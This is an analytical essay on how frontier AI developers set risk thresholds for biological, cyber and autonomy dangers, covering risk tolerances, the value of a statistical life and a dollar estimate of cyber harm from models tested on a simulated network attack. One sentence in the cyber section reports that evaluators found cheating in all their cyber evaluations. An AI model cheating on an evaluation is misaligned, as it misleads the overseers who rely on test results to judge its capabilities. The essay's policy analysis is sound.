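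Companies' policies also cover different dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that eleven of twelve policies address biological weapons in some form, but only six address automated AI research.

Perhaps the most confusing difference is the baseline against which developers compare a new model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies consider how much risk their models add relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

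The way they do so varies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the rules in force at the time:

- Microsoft measured uplift over currently available tools, including models with downloadable weights.
- Meta asked whether a model made possible an outcome that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not.
- OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar model without comparable protection. But it first had to confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it had to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

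Suppose another company releases a downloadable model that gives useful help with a chemical weapon. A Microsoft model with the same ability would then add little uplift under Microsoft's rule, although it would have added a lot before the release. The release would not change whether an OpenAI model had crossed OpenAI's threshold, because OpenAI measures uplift in this domain against the tools available in 2021. It could change only the safeguards that OpenAI had to apply.

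The companies' own texts document these differences well, but don't show how much the differences matter in practice. Two companies might make the same decision about a very dangerous model despite using different baselines. They could also disagree about a borderline model even if their wording were identical.

### Differences between domains

The reviewers' methods were not designed to find whether a company is stricter about one risk than another. The Future of Life Institute gives each company one grade for its whole framework. Stelling and colleagues ask for a risk tolerance in every domain, but they suggest that a company could state it as economic damage for cyber and as deaths for biological and chemical weapons. A company could follow that advice and still leave readers unable to tell whether the two tolerances are equally strict.

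The reviews contain some indirect evidence. The Future of Life Institute's notes for its panel record where each company defines its thresholds with numbers.

| Company | Some numbers | No numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage |
| OpenAI | Automated AI research (Critical level only) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber |
| Google DeepMind | None | All domains |
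| Meta | Cyber, loss of control | Biological and chemical weapons |
| xAI | Biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Cyber |

Meta and xAI set numerical thresholds for nearly opposite risks. Meta's April 2026 framework uses benchmark scores to sort models by cyber risk but discloses no performance thresholds for biology and chemistry. A panelist criticized this gap because biological and chemical weapons are such a severe threat. xAI has a numerical limit for biology and chemistry but none for cyber. If companies set numbers for the dangers that worried them most, their choices would probably agree more. However, the table shows only which thresholds are precise, not how strict they are. Meta's experts might be very cautious when judging a model's biological abilities, and a dangerous model might easily score below the company's cyber threshold.

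The institute's notes also show a difference in strictness between domains. In version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. The notes list a threshold in this tier for CBRN but none for cyber.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, but its *Frontier Compliance Framework* has two cyber tiers, one for meaningful assistance with attacks and one for fully autonomous operations. Both documents set thresholds for biological weapons. Whether this difference makes Anthropic more lenient on cyber depends on what each document requires in practice.

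A company can also treat domains unequally by demanding different amounts of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. A company that did this for biology but waited for clear proof in cyber would be stricter on biology, even if the two thresholds had the same wording. OpenAI, at least, has since acted without clear proof in cyber too, with Astra.

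There are good reasons to suspect that the thresholds are not equally strict, but these reviews don't establish how much they differ or which domains have the more lenient ones. That would require estimating the expected harm from a model that had just reached each threshold, which the reviewers did not attempt.

### The industry's replies

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, defends qualitative thresholds by arguing that AI developers lack the long records of older industries. When developers do use numbers, they often rely on experts' estimates. They also have to anticipate deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety deals mostly with accidents. Microsoft writes in its own framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that qualitative thresholds provide "important flexibility" while understanding of AI risk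 is still developing.

This is a reasonable answer to critics who want precise estimates of risk, but a poor one to those who want OpenAI to state its risk tolerance. OpenAI could say what annual chance of thousands of deaths it considers too high without knowing how close its models come to that limit. It might be unable to show that it was meeting the limit, but outsiders would know what it was trying to achieve.

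The lack of data also justifies vague thresholds better in some domains than in others. The Forum says that CBRN and cyber threats have historical precedents, while risks from autonomous AI are entirely new. By that reasoning, thresholds for autonomous AI should be the vaguest, yet Anthropic and OpenAI use numbers mainly for automated AI research. They can do so because they measure the speed of research, which is easier to observe than the harm that might follow. This suggests that companies use numbers where they have something convenient to measure.

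The Forum largely concedes the problem with baselines and calls for more consistent practices across the industry. It says that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards, but that a moving baseline could let risk creep upward. This explains why a company might prefer a moving baseline, but not why each company needs its own. Ziosi and colleagues classify the lack of a comparable way to measure risk as a shortcoming in implementation, their label for cases where experts broadly agree but practice lags behind. If they are right, companies could make progress on this without waiting for better science.

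Anthropic has cited uncertainty as a reason to leave a danger out of its policy altogether, which means no model can be capable enough to trigger a threshold for it. The March 2025 version of the policy left out highly persuasive AI because "this capability is not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments." Collman and colleagues argue that Anthropic could justify the omission by arguing that the risk was below a stated level, but not by saying that it didn't understand the risk. Their objection is reasonable, although nobody could estimate the level of risk with much confidence.

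The Forum says developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable in return for AI's benefits, because that depends on society's values and needs public debate. It does not discuss whether a company's thresholds should be equally strict across domains.

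## Deriving each threshold from one risk tolerance

The reviewers left open how much harm each threshold allows. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) want developers to start by stating how much harm they are willing to accept, then work back to the capability level at which a model would exceed that amount. If a developer used the same tolerance in every domain, and its estimates were good, its thresholds would all allow the same expected harm.

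### From a tolerance to a capability

Koessler and colleagues call a risk tolerance a "risk threshold". For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The developer then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to a harm. A complete map is extremely difficult to make for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios.

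Next, the developer sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. To find that level, it can supplement the risk model with records of near misses and small-scale harm, extrapolate trends, and check which assumptions affect the result most. The risk model also helps it choose safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

In the hospital example, criminals made 200 attempts a year, 2 percent succeeded, and the harm came to $20 million. Suppose the developer will accept another $10 million in harm a year. Total harm reaches $30 million when the success rate rises to 3 percent, so the threshold is the model capability that would raise the rate to that level. But if the model also attracted more criminals, and attempts rose to 250, harm would reach $30 million at a success rate of 2.4 percent. To derive the threshold, the developer therefore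 has to forecast how many attempts criminals will make as well as how much the model will help them succeed.

This procedure could loosen some thresholds. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues believed companies focused mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely that harm was. A threshold based on possibility alone can be too strict, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may improve its defenses.

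The tolerance also needs a scope, such as a single threshold or a whole domain, and a careless choice can make thresholds unequal again. US regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from rocket launches: explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI developer that gave every threshold the same tolerance would accept more harm from domains it had divided into more thresholds. A company with four CBRN thresholds would accept four times as much harm from those weapons as a company with only one, like Google DeepMind, that used the same tolerance per threshold.

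Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm over 12 months might suit companies' yearly business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. A one-year tolerance could therefore count most of the cyber harm that a model causes and miss much of the biological harm. They also give an example of a rule that counts only harm arising directly from a model's development, deployment or use. That rule would exclude job losses caused by AI, and it might exclude much of the danger from automated AI research, which would come through later systems.

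### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI give a detailed six-step method for building the risk model. They have tested it mainly on cyberattacks but also intend it for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In cyber this gives 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that are plausible, common in the past or especially open to help from AI. In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), they kept nine. They also choose the unit of harm, which for cyber is dollars.
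2. **Build a risk model for each scenario.** It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage from a success. Separating attackers from attempts helps because AI could both tempt new people to attack and let existing attackers work faster.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** The analysts use historical rates and case studies, and an expert checks the result. As a test, they gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three.
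4. **Choose risk indicators.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for AI models. A benchmark must be relevant to the scenario, and the best models must still score well below the maximum, or it can't distinguish between them.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts answer questions such as: if this is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access could develop this malware? They do this for about five levels of difficulty, discuss their answers and then revise them.
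6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and recalculates the risk each time. The result is a distribution, from which the analysts can say, for instance, that there is a certain probability of more than a certain amount of damage in a year.

A developer can use the finished risk model to find the hardest benchmark task that an AI model could solve before the estimated harm exceeded the tolerance, and set the threshold there. It first has to convert its overall tolerance into a limit for the scenarios it has modeled. Suppose it accepts $100 million a year of cyber harm. The limit is $50 million if its scenarios account for half of all cyber harm, and $20 million if they account for a fifth. A developer that overestimated this share in one domain and underestimated it in another would set unequally strict thresholds despite using a single tolerance.

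Some weaknesses of the method would affect domains unequally. Murray and colleagues say it probably underestimates total risk when rare disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modeling those disasters separately. Without that correction, a shared tolerance would be more lenient toward biological weapons than toward everyday cybercrime, because a single pandemic could outweigh everything else. The method also treats the number of attackers as independent of their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

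The estimates depend on who makes them. One risk model can take experts with a rare combination of skills up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model simulate five cybersecurity experts. The simulated experts' estimates of how much attackers would gain from a model that had mastered one of the benchmarks were substantially lower than the human experts' estimates. Lower estimates lead to a threshold that is reached later, so a company that used human experts in one domain and simulated ones in another could end up with a more lenient threshold in the second.

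*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a risk because of a recent, prominent failure or frequent discussion of the risk. After a widely reported event such as the Hugging Face break-in, experts might raise their cyber estimates by more than the evidence justified, which would make the cyber threshold stricter even though the risk tolerance hadn't changed.

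This work is all new. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes only a few publications as the field's methodological foundation. It outlines two approaches, the six-step method and a network of linked probabilities for setting risk tolerances.

### Whether the tolerance should decide

Koessler and colleagues list consistency between domains as one of several reasons to have a risk tolerance, because a company can apply the same limit, in deaths or dollars, to cyber and CBRN risks. They admit that a company could get this benefit from risk estimates alone if it used them to allocate its safety resources.

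A risk tolerance adds a commitment to act on the estimates. A company that has stated its limit in advance can't easily decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A tolerance is also defined in terms of harm to society, while a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Regulators who set a tolerance don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, so developers can look for cheaper or more effective ones.

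The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Past data is lacking, a problem the Frontier Model Forum also cites, and the worst outcomes may be rare or unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society's defenses.

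Another objection is that AI is like electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee everything people will do with it and aren't responsible for all of it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but point out that courts have long dealt with it by not always holding people liable for harms they cause. Regulators would likewise have to specify which harms count. They argue that the case for a limit is strongest when a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no other company between the developer and the user to hold accountable.

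A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To counter this, different assessors could estimate different stages of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that none of them directly estimates the total risk. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

Finally, setting any risk tolerance requires moral judgments, such as how much to value a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. But companies already make these judgments whenever they release a model, even if they don't state them.

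Koessler and colleagues want the tolerance to inform decisions but not settle them, because the risk estimates are so uncertain. A company might keep a capability threshold whose estimated risk exceeds its tolerance, either because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. Exceeding the tolerance could also lead to something milder than a ban, such as more tests or a duty to notify the board or a regulator, who might be able to veto a release. Koessler and colleagues would rely more on the tolerance as estimates improve.

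This is reasonable advice for a single decision, but it gives up much of the promised consistency. A company could excuse a high risk in the domain where its model was most useful and apply the tolerance strictly everywhere else. Publishing the estimate and the reason for the exception would still improve on current practice, because outsiders could then see that the thresholds were unequal and by roughly how much.

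### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have had numerical risk limits for decades. The table shows some that Koessler and colleagues cite. Where there are two limits, risks above the higher one are unacceptable and risks below the lower one are acceptable.

| Setting | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |
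| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million per plant per year |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million per year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 billion per year |

These numbers show that a precise limit is possible, but they don't indicate what the limit for AI should be. The last two rows concern the same number of deaths, yet the British limits are 100,000 times as lenient as the Swiss ones. An AI company that wanted a lenient limit could therefore find a respectable precedent for one. Regulators agree more about risks to individuals, for which many use a limit of one in a million per year. Koessler and colleagues think they may agree because most of them copied their limits from other industries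 or countries.

Some regulators have instead looked at the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators did so by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by airlines' revenue, and applying the same ratio to ships. This would be harder for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may not appear in any company's revenue.

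For risks between an upper and a lower limit, many industries require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. AI developers could use the same upper limit in every domain and consider the cost of safeguards only when deciding how far below that limit to reduce the risk.

### Converting deaths into dollars

Applying one risk tolerance to all three domains requires a common unit for different kinds of harm. If a company counted only deaths, a model could enable billions of dollars of theft without coming near the limit. Counting only property damage might miss most of the harm from a chemical attack that killed hundreds of people.

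Economists convert deaths into dollars with the value of a statistical life, which they base on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation currently uses that figure, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026), to judge whether safety rules and road improvements are worth their cost.

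The table below compares this figure with the rates implied by three definitions of catastrophic harm. It uses 2,000 for OpenAI's "thousands" of people and $200 billion for its "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The last column values each casualty at the department's $14.2 million.

| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Implied rate per casualty | Casualties at $14.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
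| xAI | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million | $1.4 billion |
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million | $0.7 billion |
| OpenAI | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million | $28 billion |

At the department's rate, OpenAI's definition is about seven times as strict for attacks that kill people as for attacks that only cause financial losses. SB 53's definition is also stricter for deaths, but by much less, while xAI's is slightly stricter for financial losses. OpenAI and SB 53 also count serious injuries, which are usually valued below deaths in this kind of calculation, so both definitions may be stricter about harm to people, relative to financial losses, than the table suggests.

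The smaller differences could easily disappear within the uncertainty about the value of a statistical life. In 2013, when the department's figure was $9.1 million, *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life*, by Trottenberg and Rivkin, gave analysts a low value of $5.2 million and a high value of $12.9 million to test their results with. Scaled to the department's current figure, that range would be about $8 million to $20 million. xAI's rate falls within it and SB 53's is right at the top, but OpenAI's is five times the high value.

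None of these definitions is a risk tolerance, but the rates would matter if a company used them to derive its thresholds. Suppose a company accepted one expected death a year from biological weapons and $100 million a year of damage from cyberattacks. These limits are equal at OpenAI's implied rate, but at the department's rate the cyber limit is equivalent to seven expected deaths, so the biological threshold would be seven times as strict.

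The same figures can have different effects in different laws. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, used SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion. But it put cyber in the same clause as CBRN weapons, so help to a human hacker might have counted, though SB 53 appears to exclude it. Trahan has since revised the text.

Using the department's rate everywhere would make the conversion consistent, but the rate is a rough measure of a catastrophe because it comes from decisions about small, everyday risks to individuals. It is also an American figure, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack could live anywhere. And a single rate per death can't account for the view of some regulators that one accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

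### What the tolerance covers and who sets it

Aviation's limit applies to each flight hour, so the total risk grows with the amount of flying. Murray and colleagues calculate that one failure per billion flight hours means one every 114,155 years for a single aircraft in constant flight. With 10,000 aircraft always in the air, a failure would occur about every 11 years.

A risk tolerance for AI could apply to each model, each company or the whole industry. If each model were allowed $100 million of expected harm a year, ten companies with three models each at the limit would together reach $3 billion, assuming the harms add up. A limit for each model would also be more lenient in domains where many models are dangerous. If 20 models could help with cyberattacks and only two with biological weapons, the industry could cause ten times as much expected harm through cyberattacks as through biological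 weapons without any model exceeding the limit.

Often, however, the harms from different models can't be added together, because a criminal needs only one good model. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day. Either model alone would add $150 million of harm a year, and so would both together. Koessler and colleagues say that a tolerance should at least be limited to harm that would not have happened without the model. By that test, neither company is responsible for any of the harm, since criminals could have used the other model. Both companies would stay within a $100 million limit, though either would have exceeded it if only that company had released a model.

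They see a related danger in letting each company take account of the models it expects from competitors. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A limit on the whole industry's harm, measured against a world without AI, would avoid both problems. But someone would have to divide the permitted harm among the companies, and no company can impose a share on its competitors.

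This is one reason to give the decision to governments. Koessler and colleagues also argue that, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies, regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to decide how much of it is acceptable. They prefer that regulators set the tolerance but think companies should do so in the meantime.

Legislators and campaigners have begun to ask for governments to set the limits on AI risk. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. The first of the ten gaps it found in the UK's framework was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI,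 2026) and other organizations asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

The US proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) comes closer to a common measure. Federal agencies responsible for technical standards, energy, defense, intelligence and health would create one hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level. They would model the scale on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels, publish it within six months, and test it against real incidents.

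The proposal gives no figures for deaths, dollars or probabilities, and it doesn't specify whether the same level must mean the same expected harm in every domain. Without a rule requiring this, the agencies could put a cyber model and a biological model at the same level because each was among the most capable of its kind, even if one would cause far more harm. Automated AI research isn't on the list of hazards, although the agencies might treat part of it as loss of control.

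## Cyber: from test results to dollars of expected harm

Researchers have gone further with cyber than with CBRN or autonomy in converting test scores into dollars of harm per year. Anterola and colleagues start with the current cost of cybercrime, estimate how much a capable model would add, and compare the result with a $1 billion annual reference taken from SB 53. They also propose a trigger that outside testers could check, though it is much less closely tied to the $1 billion than one might expect.

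### A baseline of $500 billion a year

The calculation starts from the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. The paper reviews 27 earlier estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Its total consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses, and $100 billion spent on prevention. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to price.

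The business part of the estimate extrapolates heavily from one survey. The UK government found that 43 percent of businesses had a breach or attack in a year, that 16 percent of those suffered some harm, and that the worst incident cost the affected businesses £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business when averaged across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues triple this figure to allow for incidents other than the worst, multiply by 1.4 million businesses, add 80 percent for the public sector, and multiply by 32, roughly the ratio of the world economy to Britain's. The tripling is their own judgment, and the survey's publisher warns against extrapolating from its cost data.

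The estimate for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans that covered six types of crime. Lukosiute and colleagues scale it up as if those six types made up 30 percent of cybercrime against individuals. They report that the share had fallen to 14 percent by 2024, and using that figure would raise the estimated losses from about $200 billion to more than $400 billion.

The estimated 90 percent interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report.

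The $1 billion reference would raise a baseline of $500 billion by 0.2 percent. Lukosiute and colleagues say that the data are far too poor to reveal changes of that size. If a developer adopted $1 billion a year as its cyber tolerance, nobody could confirm from crime figures whether its model had stayed within it.

### What a capable model adds

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts there would be, and how often those attempts would succeed, if any customer could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

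Take phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords. The baseline is 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, or $80 billion. The model adds 20 percent more attempts, and 12 percent of the new ones succeed:

0.20 × 80 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

The other nine rows work the same way.

| Kind of attack | Baseline harm per year | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm per year |
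|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Fraud through business email | $85 billion | 15% | 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | $55 billion | 10% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft and extortion of large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 60% | $6.0 billion |
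| Unknown software flaws used against well-defended targets | $25 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | $35 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale attacks | $12 billion | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Most of these inputs are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues say. They call them priors, meaning starting assumptions that evidence should replace. They chose the baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, and some of the results look odd. For example, the last row implies more than one successful $10 billion attack every year, while Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate of the damage from WannaCry, the worm that spread around the world in 2017.

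The total also counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the existing 80 million phishing attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 10 to 12 percent too, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. Making the same change in the first six rows, where the assumed success rate is higher than today's, would raise the total to about $164 billion.

The number of extra attempts is perhaps the hardest input to defend, because it depends on what criminals choose to do. The 20 percent in the phishing row, for example, does not come from a test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that tests of a model's abilities cannot show real-world risk unless analysts also study how attackers adopt new tools.

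### Who can use the model

The $67.9 billion figure applies if any customer can use the model. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues set their release factor separately for each type of attacker. The table shows three of the five types.

| Who can use the model | Low-skilled criminals | Skilled gangs | States | Total added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
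| Any customer | 1 | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting works best against low-skilled criminals, who rarely get through identity checks, and worst against states, which can pose as legitimate customers. It looks very effective here partly because most of the added harm comes from low-skilled crime. If states caused a larger share of that harm, the same vetting would prevent less of it.

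To bring expected harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, safeguards must cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what it would be with public access. That target would be about 7 percent if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and 0.7 percent if it costs $1 trillion. Safety filters alone fall far short of the target. Vetting meets it on these numbers, but would miss it if vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as Anterola and colleagues assume.

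They have no source for the factors and describe the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors. To check it, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept impostors, how often users get around the filters, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Few companies publish such figures. The only result that holds across the whole baseline interval is that expected harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview exceeds $1 billion a year, since even the low end is $13.6 billion.

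### The trigger

The trigger relies on the 32-step network attack that GPT-5.5 completed twice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the simulated network, called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network. As AISI explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the network has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, so success shows only that it can attack small, poorly defended systems.

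Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards if it completes the whole attack even once within 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with the testing software and number of attempts fixed beforehand. They prefer this to a pass rate such as 5 percent because nobody has to defend a particular percentage, and because no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marked a real change. Higher triggers would follow for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended networks.

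To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This requirement adds nothing, because with the type of interval they specify, a single success always puts the lower end above zero.

### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two models crossed this line within weeks of each other. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High. Anterola and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had six completions in ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. Under the proposed trigger, both companies would have had to add safeguards.

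The gap between the models was smaller earlier, in AISI's April tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. The score of six came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 scored three in the same later round, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic also gave the newer version to its partners.

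Anthropic had no threshold but restricted access more than OpenAI did, limiting Mythos Preview to selected organizations while GPT-5.5 was "generally available right now" (Willison, 2026). By Anterola and colleagues' estimates, GPT-5.5 with safety filters would add about $33 billion of harm a year, and Mythos Preview with vetted access about $0.3 billion. The factors behind these estimates are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that GPT-5.5's release would add more harm. OpenAI's formal threshold made its decision easier to check but did not make its release safer than Anthropic's.

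### Later results on the same network

In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models. In a simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. But it completed the attack once in ten attempts, and Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

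One completion is enough to cross the proposed trigger. If Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview in everything except its score on this network, it would add about $53 billion a year in expected harm with public access and $106 billion as a download. A clearly weaker model released as a download could thus do more expected harm than Mythos Preview would with public access.

In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best downloadable models tested before Kimi K3 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they are public, so vetting may keep harm below $1 billion only until someone publishes an equally capable model.

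AISI also reports that a full attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although neither model is as capable as Mythos Preview. The calculation includes 5,000 extra ransomware attacks on large firms, which add $12 billion of harm. At $85 each, computing for all 5,000 would cost $425,000. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that once models can attack without human help, the number of attacks may depend on the models rather than on how many criminals there are. Their estimate could then be far too low.

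The trigger now does little to distinguish between the leading models. OpenAI has rated a later model, Astra, at its higher Critical level. AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, so a tester would also have to check how a model completed the attack before counting it.

### Where the trigger and the tolerance part

If Anterola and colleagues had derived their trigger from a tolerance of $1 billion of harm a year, a model that just reached the trigger would add about that much harm a year. They calculated the added harm at three levels of performance on the simulated network, assuming public access to the model at each level.

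| Full completions | Model at that level | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Earlier frontier models | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | Mythos Preview | $67.9 billion |

Even a model that never completes the attack has an expected harm about 50 times the reference. The test score affects only the two rows for large firms, which contribute at most $18 billion. The rest of the expected harm, mostly from phishing, email fraud and common malware, doesn't depend on the score.

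The $49.9 billion is partly an artifact, because Anterola and colleagues keep all the other rows at Mythos Preview's level. It describes a model that is as useful as Mythos Preview for phishing but useless for breaking into large firms. Earlier models were probably less useful for phishing as well. But with the success rate and cost in the phishing row, an increase of just over 1 percent in phishing attempts would be enough to reach $1 billion. A developer that took the tolerance seriously would want to test how much a model helps with phishing. It would probably have had to act years before any model could take over a network.

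Even the $18 billion is uncertain, because Anterola and colleagues use the completion rate on an undefended network, 60 percent, as the success rate against real companies. When they instead multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they get 8.4 percent. They don't resolve this sevenfold difference. With the lower figure, the two rows would add about $2.5 billion, and the test score would hardly affect the total.

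Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger would stand even if the dollar figures changed. That is a fair defense of it as a minimum that rival companies could agree on, since it is simple and outsiders can check it. But it makes the trigger an ordinary capability threshold, chosen because the ability is striking and measurable. The amount of harm the trigger allows still matters to anyone who wants equally strict thresholds. On these numbers, it allows around $50 billion a year, equivalent to about 3,500 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death. The $1 billion tolerance is equivalent to about 70 deaths. A biological threshold that matched the cyber trigger would therefore be 50 times as lenient as one that matched the cyber tolerance.

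### Defensive benefits

The calculation covers only the harm that attackers do with AI. Defenders also use AI to find and fix flaws, filter phishing messages and spot intruders. Anterola and colleagues think these defenses are most advanced against phishing, email fraud and other common attacks, which make up 73 percent of their total. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from those attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

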